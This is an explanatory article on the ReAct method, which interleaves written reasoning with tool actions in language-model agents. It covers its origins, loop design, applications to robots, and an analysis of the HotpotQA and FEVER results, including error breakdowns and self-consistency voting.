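# ReAct: alternating reasoning and action in language-model agents, from question answering to robots and drones

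## Language models that reason and language models that act

ReAct, short for "reason and act", is a method for running a language model as an agent, a program that looks at the result of each step in a task before choosing the next. The model writes some brief reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in *ReAct* (2022) as a way of writing prompts. Most models that use tools now run the same loop, and engineers have also used it to direct robots and drones.

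A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each candidate for what comes next. The probability of a whole text $W$ is then a product,

$$p(W) = \prod_{j} p(w_j \mid w_{<j}),$$

where each piece of text $w_j$ depends on the pieces before it. To generate text, software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The text supplied at the start is the prompt. Changing the prompt changes the model's behaviour without any retraining, so a user who wants a new behaviour can describe it in the prompt or show it there. An exemplar is a worked example of a solved task, placed in the prompt for the model to imitate.

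Yao and colleagues explain their idea with a kitchen example, which can also illustrate the other terms. A cook opens the cupboard to get the salt. This is an action, because it is done in the world outside the cook's head. The cook then sees that the salt jar is empty, which is an observation. Deciding to use soy sauce and pepper instead is a thought. It changes nothing in the kitchen, but it affects what the cook does next. The context is everything the cook has to go on at that moment, including the recipe, what the guests asked for and what is already in the pot.

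A language-model agent's thoughts, actions and observations are all text, or sometimes images. The model only writes, and a surrounding program finds the command in its output, runs it and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before it writes again. The full record of one attempt, with its thoughts, actions and observations in order, is called a trajectory.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

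In 2022 researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In the best-known work on reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google found that large models solve multi-step problems better when the exemplars in the prompt show the working. One exemplar asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first writes out that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary exemplar, but after the chain-of-thought version it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got the correct answer, 9.

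PaLM 540B is a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given eight such exemplars, it achieved the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a standard set of math word problems.

Two of the control experiments are also relevant to ReAct because they test whether the written reasoning itself improves the answers. In one, the model replaced the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. It scored about as well as with no reasoning, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. In the other, the model gave its reasoning after the answer, and the gain again disappeared. The gain therefore depended on writing the steps in words before the answer. The method helped the models of 2022 only once they reached around 100 billion parameters, and smaller ones wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

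A model using chain-of-thought prompting has no access to anything outside itself. Yao and colleagues give an example from FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. The claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The model correctly wrote that the film was American, but also wrote that it was made in 2010, and concluded that the evidence supported the claim. The logic was valid, but the date was false and the model had no way to check it. The ReAct agent searched for the title, found that the film came out in 2007 and rejected the claim.

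Looking things up does not always lead to the right answer, though. Another claim in the same small, randomly chosen batch was that Soyuz, the Russian spacecraft, was part of the American space program. The correct label was "refutes". The chain-of-thought answer was "supports", on the grounds that NASA and Russia had worked together on the International Space Station. ReAct ran two searches, found no passage that settled the matter and answered "not enough info".

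### Systems that only acted

WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is a clear example of acting without written reasoning. OpenAI built it to answer long, open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the part of the page it was looking at and a few other details. It had to reply with one command from a fixed list: search, click a link, find some text, quote a passage, scroll, go back, or stop and answer. Any other text counted as an invalid action, which used up a step and had no other effect, so the format left no room for written reasoning. The model also started each step with a fresh context, with only the summary as a memory of earlier steps.

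An ordinary language model has not been trained on the format of these commands, so OpenAI collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them. The team also collected around 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers. They trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used it to pick the best of 64 attempts at each question. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answer on Reddit 69% of the time.

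Those are good results, and they make it hard to argue that an agent needs written thoughts to be useful. Yao and colleagues object mainly that WebGPT depended on thousands of time-consuming human examples and judgements, whereas they hoped to need only a handful of examples.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google robot system that used a language model to choose from a fixed list of actions the robot could perform. On its longest tasks, most failures came from the model stopping too early, for example after bringing one object but not the second. The label "action-only" fits SayCan a little loosely, because in one variant the model wrote a short "Explanation" of the request before planning. This helped with requests such as one for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, but the model wrote the explanation only once, before the first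 step.

The missing second object is a lost sub-goal, a part of the task that the agent drops along the way. Yao and colleagues show another in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, where the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. An act-only agent, which takes actions and reads observations but writes no thoughts, picked up a knife, walked to another countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink without having gone to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent kept moving between countertops and repeating the same commands. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent wrote that it now needed to go to the sink and clean the knife, and then did so.

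The researchers chose this one game as an illustration, so it shows how thoughts could help but not how often they do. Once the model has written down the next sub-goal, that sentence is in the context when the model picks its next action. The act-only agent has to work out its progress from the list of moves alone before each action.

### How robot software is layered

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Agentic AI* that software agents usually assume they can retry or ignore a failed step, while physical actions may be irreversible. An agent that gives a wrong command in a text game loses a turn, but a robot that receives one may drop a knife. Robot engineers had reasons to separate deciding from moving long before language models existed. The design that became dominant has three layers, with a planner at the top, a layer below it that sequences actions, and a controller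 at the bottom that reacts to the world.

The lowest layer, motor control, turns a target position into movements of joints or wheels. The next layer consists of skills, which are ready-made behaviours that other software can call by name. In Liu and colleagues' system, a four-legged robot has a skill called "navigate", which takes a location as its argument, and a humanoid has one for picking up an object and placing it somewhere. Each skill has preconditions that must be true before it can run. For instance, a robot delivering a load may not set off until the load is on board. The planner, which is a language model in the systems discussed here, decides which skill to run next.

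*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a system with three layers. At the top, a language model interprets the instruction. In the middle, a second language model turns each sub-task into a call to ROS 2, widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot. At the bottom, MoveIt2, a motion-planning package, calculates the joint angles and a collision-free path. A ReAct loop fits naturally into the top layer. In *ALRM* (2026), a system for robot arms, the planner cycles through thought, action and observation. Each action is a sub-task in plain language, which a separate executor carries out, returning a summary as the observation.

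A vision-language-action model, by contrast, is a neural network trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) named this type of model in *RT-2*. They took models that could already answer questions about images and trained them further on robot demonstrations, with every movement rewritten as a string of eight whole numbers so that the models could predict it as text. One number signals whether to stop, three give the change in the hand's position, three its rotation, and the last sets the gripper. Apart from the stop signal, each quantity can take 256 values.

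The technique was slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, issued one to three commands a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version issued about five. Google DeepMind announced a newer model of this type in November 2026. Parada (2026) presents it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

Planners remain useful alongside vision-language-action models. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) write that such a model struggles alone with long tasks because its training data consists mostly of short clips, and because training on movements often damages the reasoning ability it started with. Many recent systems therefore add a second model above it, which looks at the scene and gives the lower model a short instruction in words. The upper model takes a lot of computation, so it runs less often. When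 it runs on a fixed timer, Hu and colleagues recommend an interval of roughly four to eight seconds. Google has also been developing models for this kind of coordination. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) list the orchestration of tools and collaboration between robots among the model's main improvements.

### Where ReAct came from

Seven researchers at Princeton University and Google released the ReAct paper in October 2022. Its first author, Shunyu Yao, did the work during an internship at Google. That November, he and a Google colleague described it for a wider audience in *ReAct*, a post on Google's research blog (Yao and Cao, 2022). The post presented ReAct as a combination of "reason only" and "act only" systems. The conference version, *ReAct* (2023), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Kigali, Rwanda, in May 2023.

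For the original ReAct method, the researchers gave an unmodified PaLM 540B one to six examples of a person solving a similar task and writing down their thoughts alongside their actions. They claimed that this was the first demonstration of a language model combining reasoning and action in an interactive environment, with each result feeding into the next decision. The closest precedent they named was Inner Monologue, a robot system from earlier in 2022. They considered its "monologue" too narrow to count as reasoning because it covered only the state of the scene and what remained to be done.

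Yao and colleagues also claimed that, on question answering and fact checking, access to Wikipedia lets ReAct overcome the invented facts and accumulating errors of chain-of-thought reasoning. This is worded more strongly than the rest of the paper supports. In the body of the text they call ReAct "competitive" with chain-of-thought prompting on these tasks, and their best scores came from using the two together. They reported that ReAct beat agents trained on far more examples on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively in success rate, the share of attempts that complete the whole task. They also claimed that because the thoughts are in plain language, a person can read them to see where an attempt went wrong and can edit one to put the agent back on course.

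Designers of such an agent must decide which actions the model can take, what it sees after each one, and how often it should write a thought. Evaluators must also choose what to compare the agent with, because a success rate alone does not show whether the thoughts made any difference.

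## How to write a ReAct loop

Yao and colleagues start from an ordinary agent and add one thing to it. At each time step $t$, the ordinary agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of available actions. Its context is the record of everything it has observed and done so far,

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each action $a_t$ in context $c_t$. In ALFWorld, the action space $\mathcal{A}$ includes commands such as "go to fridge 1" and "open fridge 1".

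ReAct enlarges the set of actions to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is all of language. If the agent's output $\hat{a}_t$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, the environment runs it and returns an observation. If it belongs to $\mathcal{L}$, it is a thought. Nothing happens outside the agent, no observation comes back, and the context grows by the thought alone:

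$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

An agent could write endlessly many sentences, but few of them would help. Learning from scratch which ones are useful would be very hard. ReAct therefore needs a large language model, which already gives most of its probability to sensible sentences.

*ReAcTree* (2025), which describes a planner for long household tasks, restates the policy with the prompt included: $a_t \sim p_{\text{LLM}}(\cdot \mid P, g, c_t)$. The model samples its next output $a_t$ given the goal $g$, the context $c_t$ and a prompt $P$ made up of general instructions and exemplars. The model's parameters stay fixed, so building a ReAct agent mainly means choosing $\mathcal{A}$ and writing $P$.

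### Why a thought can help

A thought brings in no information from outside, and the model is the same before and after writing it. Only the model's input changes. *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) splits each step in two. The model first draws a thought $t_i$ given the current state $s_{i-1}$, then an action given both:

$$P(a_i, t_i \mid s_{i-1}) = P(a_i \mid t_i, s_{i-1})\,P(t_i \mid s_{i-1}).$$

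In the knife game, once the model had written the thought about going to the sink, it could produce the command "go to sinkbasin 1" almost by copying words already in its context. Yao and colleagues expect thoughts to help most when the link between context and action is implicit and takes a lot of computation to work out.

The same paper on agent strategies concludes that generating thoughts makes the right actions more likely, but its formula shows only that thoughts change the probabilities of actions. A thought containing a false statement can make the wrong action more likely in the same way.

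In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) examine when training by reward leads an agent to think before acting. In their model, a thought changes only an internal "thought state" and earns no reward. They prove that an optimal policy never thinks, because it could take the same action immediately and thinking only delays the reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor $\gamma < 1$, so writing $k$ thoughts before acting multiplies the value of what follows by $\gamma^k$.

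An imperfect policy can gain from thinking if it behaves better in one thought state than in another. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a track of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. Their agent starts in a thought state in which it always walks away from the reward, but it can switch to a second state in which it always walks towards the reward. After one round of training, the agent switches to the second state and then walks to the reward. After four rounds it no longer switches when the reward is close, and after ten it never switches.

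On this account, a thought helps by bringing out a better behaviour that the model already contains. This fits ReAct, which doesn't change the model's parameters, and suggests that thoughts are unnecessary on steps the model would get right anyway. However, Hanna and Corrado assume that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks. They consider this reasonable for text and board games but a problem for tasks like driving, where waiting has consequences.

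### Building the loop

The first job is to define the actions. For questions about Wikipedia, Yao and colleagues allowed three:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns the names of five similar ones.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" command in a web browser.
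- `finish[answer]` ends the task with that answer.

Although better search tools existed in 2022, ReAct used weak ones to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model reason about what to look for. The choice of actions also limits the damage an agent can do. The agents in these experiments could not edit Wikipedia, and their WebShop purchases spent no real money.

The next step is to write the exemplars. The researchers randomly picked six training questions from HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and three claims from FEVER. They worked through each by hand. They did not select the exemplars for quality or follow a set scheme when writing the thoughts, and adding more exemplars did not improve the results. But tasks with many possible actions need more exemplars, which could exceed the prompt length limit at the time.

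An agent's thoughts can repeat the wording of its exemplars. One FEVER exemplar checks the claim that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003. The page confirms the position but not the year, so the last thought ends "I am not sure if this claim is true or not" and the answer is "not enough info". When the agent later failed to find a passage about Soyuz and the American space program, it ended its last thought with the same words and gave the same answer, which this time was wrong.

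A builder can also describe the format in words. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) uses an ALFWorld prompt that tells the model to choose between "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" on each turn. If it chooses "THOUGHT", it must also give an action in the same turn.

With the actions and prompt in place, the program runs as follows.

```
context = instructions + exemplars + task
repeat up to max_steps times:
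    output = model(context), stopping after one thought or action
    context = context + output
    if output is a thought:
        continue
    if output is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = environment.run(output)
    context = context + observation
return "no answer"
```

The stopping rule in the third line is easy to overlook. The program has to cut off the model's output after each action and insert the real result. Otherwise the model, which predicts text, will write a plausible but invented observation and continue from it. Many newer models have built-in tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function. These make it easier for the program to find the action.

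A failed action should still return an observation, preferably one that helps the agent choose its next step. In one exemplar, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no matching page and returns a list of similar titles. In the next thought, the agent picks the film from the list, whereas it would have had to guess if the search had returned only "error".

The step limit is necessary because some agents never finish, for example when they get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps for HotpotQA and five for FEVER, and found that more steps did not help. Their count treats a thought, an action and an observation together as one step, while in the pseudocode a separate thought counts as its own step. *Efficient Agents* (2025) compares limits of 4, 8 and 12 steps for an agent that also writes plans. Raising the limit improved accuracy considerably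 up to a point, after which it only added cost. The right limit depends on the task, so a builder has to find it by trial and error.

The researchers' own repository, *ReAct Prompting*, has working code for GPT-3, with a separate notebook for each of their four tasks.

### The Colorado orogeny question

The appendices to *ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models* (2022) give the prompts in full. The first HotpotQA example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. A person wrote the example for the model to imitate, so it shows how the loop is meant to work but isn't evidence of what the model could do.

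1. The first thought makes a plan: search for the Colorado orogeny, find the area its eastern sector extends into, then find that area's elevation range. The action is `search[Colorado orogeny]`. The observation describes an episode of mountain building in Colorado and surrounding areas.

2. The second thought points out that this text does not mention the eastern sector, so the next step is to look for those words. The action `lookup[eastern sector]` returns a sentence saying that the sector extends into the High Plains.

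3. The third thought picks out the High Plains as the area in question and returns to the last part of the plan, the elevation. The action is `search[High Plains]`. The observation says only that the name refers to one of two distinct land regions.

4. The fourth thought deals with this setback by changing the search term to the High Plains in the United States. The action `search[High Plains (United States)]` returns a passage saying that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

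5. The fifth thought takes the range from that passage and states that it answers the question. The action is `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]`.

The fourth step depends on knowledge that isn't in the observations. The returned text did not name the two regions, but whoever wrote the exemplar knew that an area next to Colorado would be in the United States. A model has to supply such knowledge from its training.

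To make the act-only exemplar, the researchers deleted the five thoughts and kept the five actions and four observations. For chain-of-thought prompting, they kept only a short piece of reasoning, which states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and gives the elevation as if from memory. All three prompts use the same question and answer, so the comparison does not depend on one having easier examples.

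### How often to write a thought

The Colorado trajectory has a thought before every action. Yao and colleagues used these dense thoughts for question answering and fact checking, where tasks take only a few actions and most of the difficulty is in the reasoning. An ALFWorld task can take more than 50 actions, many of them routine, such as walking to the next cupboard. So for ALFWorld and WebShop, they wrote exemplars with sparse thoughts, placed only where they seemed useful, and let the model decide when to write its own.

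In the successful knife trajectory, the agent started with two thoughts, one dividing the task into finding, cleaning and placing the knife, and the other listing likely places to look. It then made 11 moves without a thought until it saw a knife. After that it wrote a thought each time it finished a part of the task. In total it wrote five thoughts and took 16 actions. It also walked past six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any or writing a thought about it, and was lucky that there was a knife on a countertop.

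In these two environments, the model writes each thought as a command beginning with "think", and the program always replies "OK." The formal definition has no observation after a thought, but this fixed reply is nearly equivalent because it contains no information about the world. It also lets the program treat every output the same way.

The researchers' exemplars contain several kinds of thought, which differ with the task.

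| Task | What the thought does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and claims | Breaks the question into steps | Search for one magazine, then the other, and see which started first |
| | Picks a fact out of an observation | *Arthur's Magazine* was started in 1844 |
| | Changes the search | The page does not say who Milhouse is named after, so look up "named after" |
| | Uses common sense | One film is about a politician, so the other must be about Finnish rock groups |
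| | Does arithmetic | 1844 is less than 1989 |
| | States the answer | *Arthur's Magazine* was started first |
| Household game | Breaks the goal into parts | Find a lettuce, clean it, then put it on the dining table |
| | Guesses where an object is | A lettuce is likely to be in the fridge or on the dining table |
| | Records progress and names the next part | The lettuce is clean, so take it to the table |
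| Online shop | Decides which product to look at | Two deodorants match and cost under $50, so check the first |
| | Checks the options before buying | This one comes in the right scent and size |

The act-only exemplars for ALFWorld are supposed to be the same trajectories without any thoughts. But the one printed for a cleaning task still contains a thought, in which the agent notes that the lettuce is clean and has to go on the dining table. The paper doesn't explain this, and it may be a slip in preparing the appendix. If the experiments used the prompt as printed, the act-only agent had slightly more help than its name suggests.

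Later work supports fitting the number of thoughts to the task. *Game-TARS* (2025), a paper on an agent that plays video games, compares no thinking, thinking at every step and sparse thinking. Thinking at every step improved play considerably in 2048, a number puzzle in which each move affects the later ones. In Doom, a fast shooting game, it caused delays and made the agent play worse. Sparse thinking gave the best balance of performance and computation. With it, the agent still reasoned at every move in 2048 but very little in Doom. Doom keeps moving while the agent writes its thoughts, a situation that Hanna and Corrado's model leaves out.

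A simpler option is to have the model reason at fixed intervals. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) includes a prompt under which the agent writes a plan every $K$ steps and only acts in between. This keeps the amount of computation predictable, but if a plan fails, the agent may have to wait several steps before it can reconsider. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) instead has the model choose at every turn whether to write reasoning or leave it empty. One of its baselines is the original sparse prompting, which it calls "Sparse ReAct".

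In March 2025, Anthropic offered the choice in another form by giving its model Claude a "think" tool. According to the definition reproduced in Willison (2025), *The "think" tool*, the tool gets no new information and changes no data, and only adds the thought to the log. This is ReAct's definition of a thought, rewritten as a function the model can call.

Anthropic tested the tool on simulated customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about the airline's rules together raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 37% to 57%. The tool alone raised it less, so much of the gain probably came from the examples. On retail tasks, where the rules are simpler, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic found no benefit when a task needed only one tool call or had few rules to follow. It has since advised developers to use Claude's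 built-in extended thinking in most cases.

### Editing a thought midway

Each thought stays in the context and influences what the model writes next, so a person can redirect the agent by editing one. Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with an ALFWorld game about finding a keychain. The agent failed after writing a false statement in its thought at step 17. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to the thought at step 23, the agent changed course and completed the task.

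An edited thought can correct a mistaken belief or change the goal, and the model then works out the individual actions itself. The researchers argue that editing thoughts takes much less work than typing out dozens of actions by hand. They also argue that an act-only agent would be hard to redirect, because correcting a few of its actions might not change how it chooses the rest.

The demonstration covers one game. The researchers do not report how often such edits work or whether they tried any that failed. They also did not test their claim about act-only agents by editing one. The person editing had already seen a failed attempt and could put hints about the solution into the thought. Someone supervising an agent as it works would have to notice the false statement before knowing how the attempt turns out. Yao and colleagues call the idea an exciting direction and leave more systematic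 study to future work.

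## Results on question answering and fact checking

Yao and colleagues tested the loop with PaLM 540B on HotpotQA (six exemplars and up to seven steps) and FEVER (three exemplars and up to five steps). Newer models have since surpassed these 2022 scores, but the experiments are still useful because they compare the same model on the same tasks with thoughts alone, actions alone, both, and neither.

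### What the two tests measure

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write a question that needed both. One worker asked about the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other names the earlier band, Malfunkshun. For testing, the researchers kept only questions that a good system of the time could not answer with confidence. In an easier version of the test, the system receives ten paragraphs, including the two that the worker saw. PaLM received only the question, so the facts had to come from its training or from a search.

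For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) produced 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled each claim "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". Their agreement was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some labels are open to dispute. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), only about 12% of the claims need evidence from more than one page. One good search can therefore be enough to check most claims, whereas a HotpotQA question usually takes two.

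The FEVER score here is accuracy, the share of claims labeled correctly. This is more lenient than scoring that also requires a system to find the right evidence. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built in 2018 scored 50.9% on labels alone and 31.9% when it also had to supply the evidence.

HotpotQA uses exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if its text is the same as the reference answer. One question was which detective series created by Steve Franks featured the actor Kurt Fuller. The model answered "Psych", but the reference answer was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama", so it scored nothing. Other work on HotpotQA, such as *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019), also reports F1, which gives credit for a partial match. Exact match can even penalise an agent for being up to date. Yao and colleagues give the example of a question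 about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset came out. ReAct found the newer figure, which did not match the old reference answer.

### ReAct alone against the alternatives

In standard prompting, the examples contain only questions and answers, so the model answers immediately from memory. The other three methods add written reasoning, access to Wikipedia, or both.

| Method | Thoughts | Wikipedia | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
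|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | No | No | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | Yes | No | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act-only | No | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Yes | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone scored two points lower than chain-of-thought prompting. It also scored lower than standard prompting, which involved no reasoning or searching. On FEVER, ReAct had the best score of the four methods, 4.6 points above chain-of-thought prompting.

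Adding thoughts to an agent that can already search raises its score by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER (the difference between the last two rows). For the claim about *Reign Over Me*, for example, the act-only agent searched for the same page as the ReAct agent but wrote nothing about the film's date and answered "supports".

Access to Wikipedia had a less consistent effect. Adding it to a model that already wrote out its reasoning raised the score by 4.6 points on FEVER and lowered it by two on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues point out that true and false claims may differ only in a small detail, which makes an accurate source valuable on FEVER. On HotpotQA, the agent generally has to find two pages with a search tool that needs almost the exact title, so it has more chances to fail.

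The differences between methods are small enough for the choice of questions to matter. The researchers' code page on GitHub lists results for 500 random questions from each dataset. There the PaLM agent scored 29.4 on HotpotQA and 62.2 on FEVER, compared with 27.4 and 60.9 in the main results. That two-point shift on HotpotQA is as large as ReAct's deficit against chain-of-thought prompting. It is also about what chance would produce, since a score near 28% on 500 questions has a standard error of

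$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{500}} \approx 0.02,$$

or two percentage points. The gap of 4.6 points on FEVER is harder to put down to chance.

The choice of model can affect scores more than the choice of method. On the same page, GPT-3 scores 30.4 on HotpotQA, slightly above PaLM, but 54 on FEVER, eight points below PaLM. A developer on the site Ready Tensor reports rerunning the HotpotQA test with GPT-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 36.4, ReAct 29.4 and act-only 28.2. This is a single informal rerun, but the three methods rank in the same order as with PaLM, and chain-of-thought prompting has a wider lead.

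A weak model may be unable to run the loop at all. *Reasoning Court* (2025) reports that Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model scored 14.0% on HotpotQA and 2.0% on FEVER as a ReAct agent because it did not follow the format. Random guessing among FEVER's three labels would score about 33%, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable label.

### Where the attempts went wrong

To find out why ReAct did worse on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 trajectories by hand. They took 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect answers from each of ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting, judging correctness by exact match.

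A correct answer can come from bad reasoning, which the researchers call a false positive. One question was whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first. The ReAct agent found a page about a district of Venice called San Marco, found no page for About Time, wrote that it was a 2013 film, and concluded, correctly, that San Marco came first. Chain-of-thought prompting produced the correct founding dates for Vanderbilt University (1873) and Emory University (1836), concluded that Vanderbilt was older, and then gave the correct answer, "Emory University". False positives made up 6% of ReAct's correct answers and 14% of those from chain-of-thought prompting.

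ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting differ much more in their incorrect answers than in their correct ones. Hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, caused 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. In one chain-of-thought failure, the model wrote that a journal first appeared in 1916, when the reference answer was 1909. ReAct failed most often through reasoning errors, which caused 47% of its failures compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting. Yao and colleagues suggest that having to alternate thoughts with actions makes the reasoning less flexible. In a further 23% of ReAct's failures, a search returned nothing useful and the agent did not recover.

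These percentages describe the correct and incorrect groups separately. To turn them into shares of all questions, multiply each by the size of its group. ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly and 94% of those answers had sound reasoning, while the figures for chain-of-thought prompting are 29.4% and 86%:

$$0.274 \times 0.94 \approx 0.258, \qquad 0.294 \times 0.86 \approx 0.253.$$

So ReAct answered about 25.8% of questions correctly with sound reasoning, and chain-of-thought prompting about 25.3%. The same calculation for the failures uses the share of questions each method got wrong, which was 72.6% for ReAct and 70.6% for chain-of-thought prompting.

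| Outcome on HotpotQA | ReAct, % of group | Chain-of-thought, % of group | ReAct, % of all questions | Chain-of-thought, % of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with sound reasoning | 94 | 86 | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| Correct, with false reasoning or facts | 6 | 14 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Incorrect: reasoning error | 47 | 16 | 34.1 | 11.3 |
| Incorrect: useless search | 23 | – | 16.7 | – |
| Incorrect: hallucination | 0 | 56 | 0 | 39.5 |
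| Incorrect: right answer in different words | 29 | 28 | 21.1 | 19.8 |

ReAct's half-point lead in the top row is too small to mean anything. In a group of 50, each trajectory counts for 2%. If the researchers had labelled just one more of ReAct's correct answers a false positive, its figure would have fallen from 25.8% to 25.2% and the lead would have gone. The false-positive rates themselves amount to three trajectories against seven, a difference that could easily arise by chance. But chance cannot plausibly explain 28 hallucinations against none. (ReAct's 47%, 23% and 29% are not multiples of 2%, so its group of failures cannot have been exactly 50.)

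The figure of 0% is a share of failures only. ReAct also used false reasoning or facts in 6% of its correct answers, so it did hallucinate on some questions and reached the right answer by luck. Even among failures, finding no hallucinations in about 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 6%. Searching Wikipedia greatly reduced invented facts in this sample but did not eliminate them.

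The bottom row shows how strict exact match is. For about a fifth of all questions, the researchers considered the answer right even though it did not match the reference text. Counting these answers as correct would raise both methods' scores to nearly 50%, and ReAct would still not be ahead.

### The repetition loop

In a common ReAct error that did not occur with chain-of-thought prompting, the agent repeated the same thought and action until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues count this as a reasoning error because the agent fails to work out what to do next, but they do not say how much of the 47% it accounts for.

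They suspect the cause is greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the piece of text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose a search fails and the agent tries it again. Wikipedia returns the same result, so the context now contains the same thought, action and observation twice. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue that pattern, and greedy decoding never picks a less probable continuation that might break it.

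The researchers suggest beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and compares their overall probabilities, but did not test it. It may not help much, since it also selects probable text, and after a few repetitions another repetition is probable. A builder could instead have the program check for repeated actions and return an observation pointing them out. Allowing more steps would not solve the repetition problem. Of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA used all seven steps and 1.33% on FEVER used all five, so an agent still working at the limit is unlikely to be close to an answer.

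### Voting and switching

Chain-of-thought prompting invents facts and ReAct gets stuck, so Yao and colleagues tried switching to the other method when one seemed to be failing. They needed a sign of failure that they could check without knowing the right answer. For chain-of-thought prompting, they used self-consistency.

Self-consistency has the model answer the same question many times and takes a vote. Greedy decoding would give the same text each time, so the program samples instead, sometimes choosing less probable words. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of thought per question. If $a_k$ is the answer at the end of chain $k$, the number of votes for an answer $a$ is

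$$v(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a),$$

where $n = 21$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The method returns the answer with the most votes. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the reason for expecting this to work: several lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. The vote is no help when the model has the same false belief in every chain.

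*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency and showed that it improved arithmetic in all four language models tested. Yao and colleagues found that it raised the score of chain-of-thought prompting from 29.4 to 33.4 on HotpotQA and from 56.3 to 60.4 on FEVER. They also quote similar HotpotQA scores from earlier work with the same model, *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), where it raised the score from 28.9 to 33.8.

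Researchers often call this a majority vote, but as Wang and colleagues note, it is strictly a plurality vote, because the winning answer may have less than half the votes. Yao and colleagues use that as the warning sign. They tested two rules:

- **ReAct, then voting.** Run ReAct. If it gives no answer within the step limit, use the answer from the vote.
- **Voting, then ReAct.** Take the vote. If the winning answer has fewer than $n/2$ votes, which means ten or fewer out of 21, run ReAct instead.

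Yao and colleagues describe this as letting the model decide when to switch, though in practice the surrounding program applies a fixed rule.

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Voting alone | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then voting | 35.1 | 62.0 |
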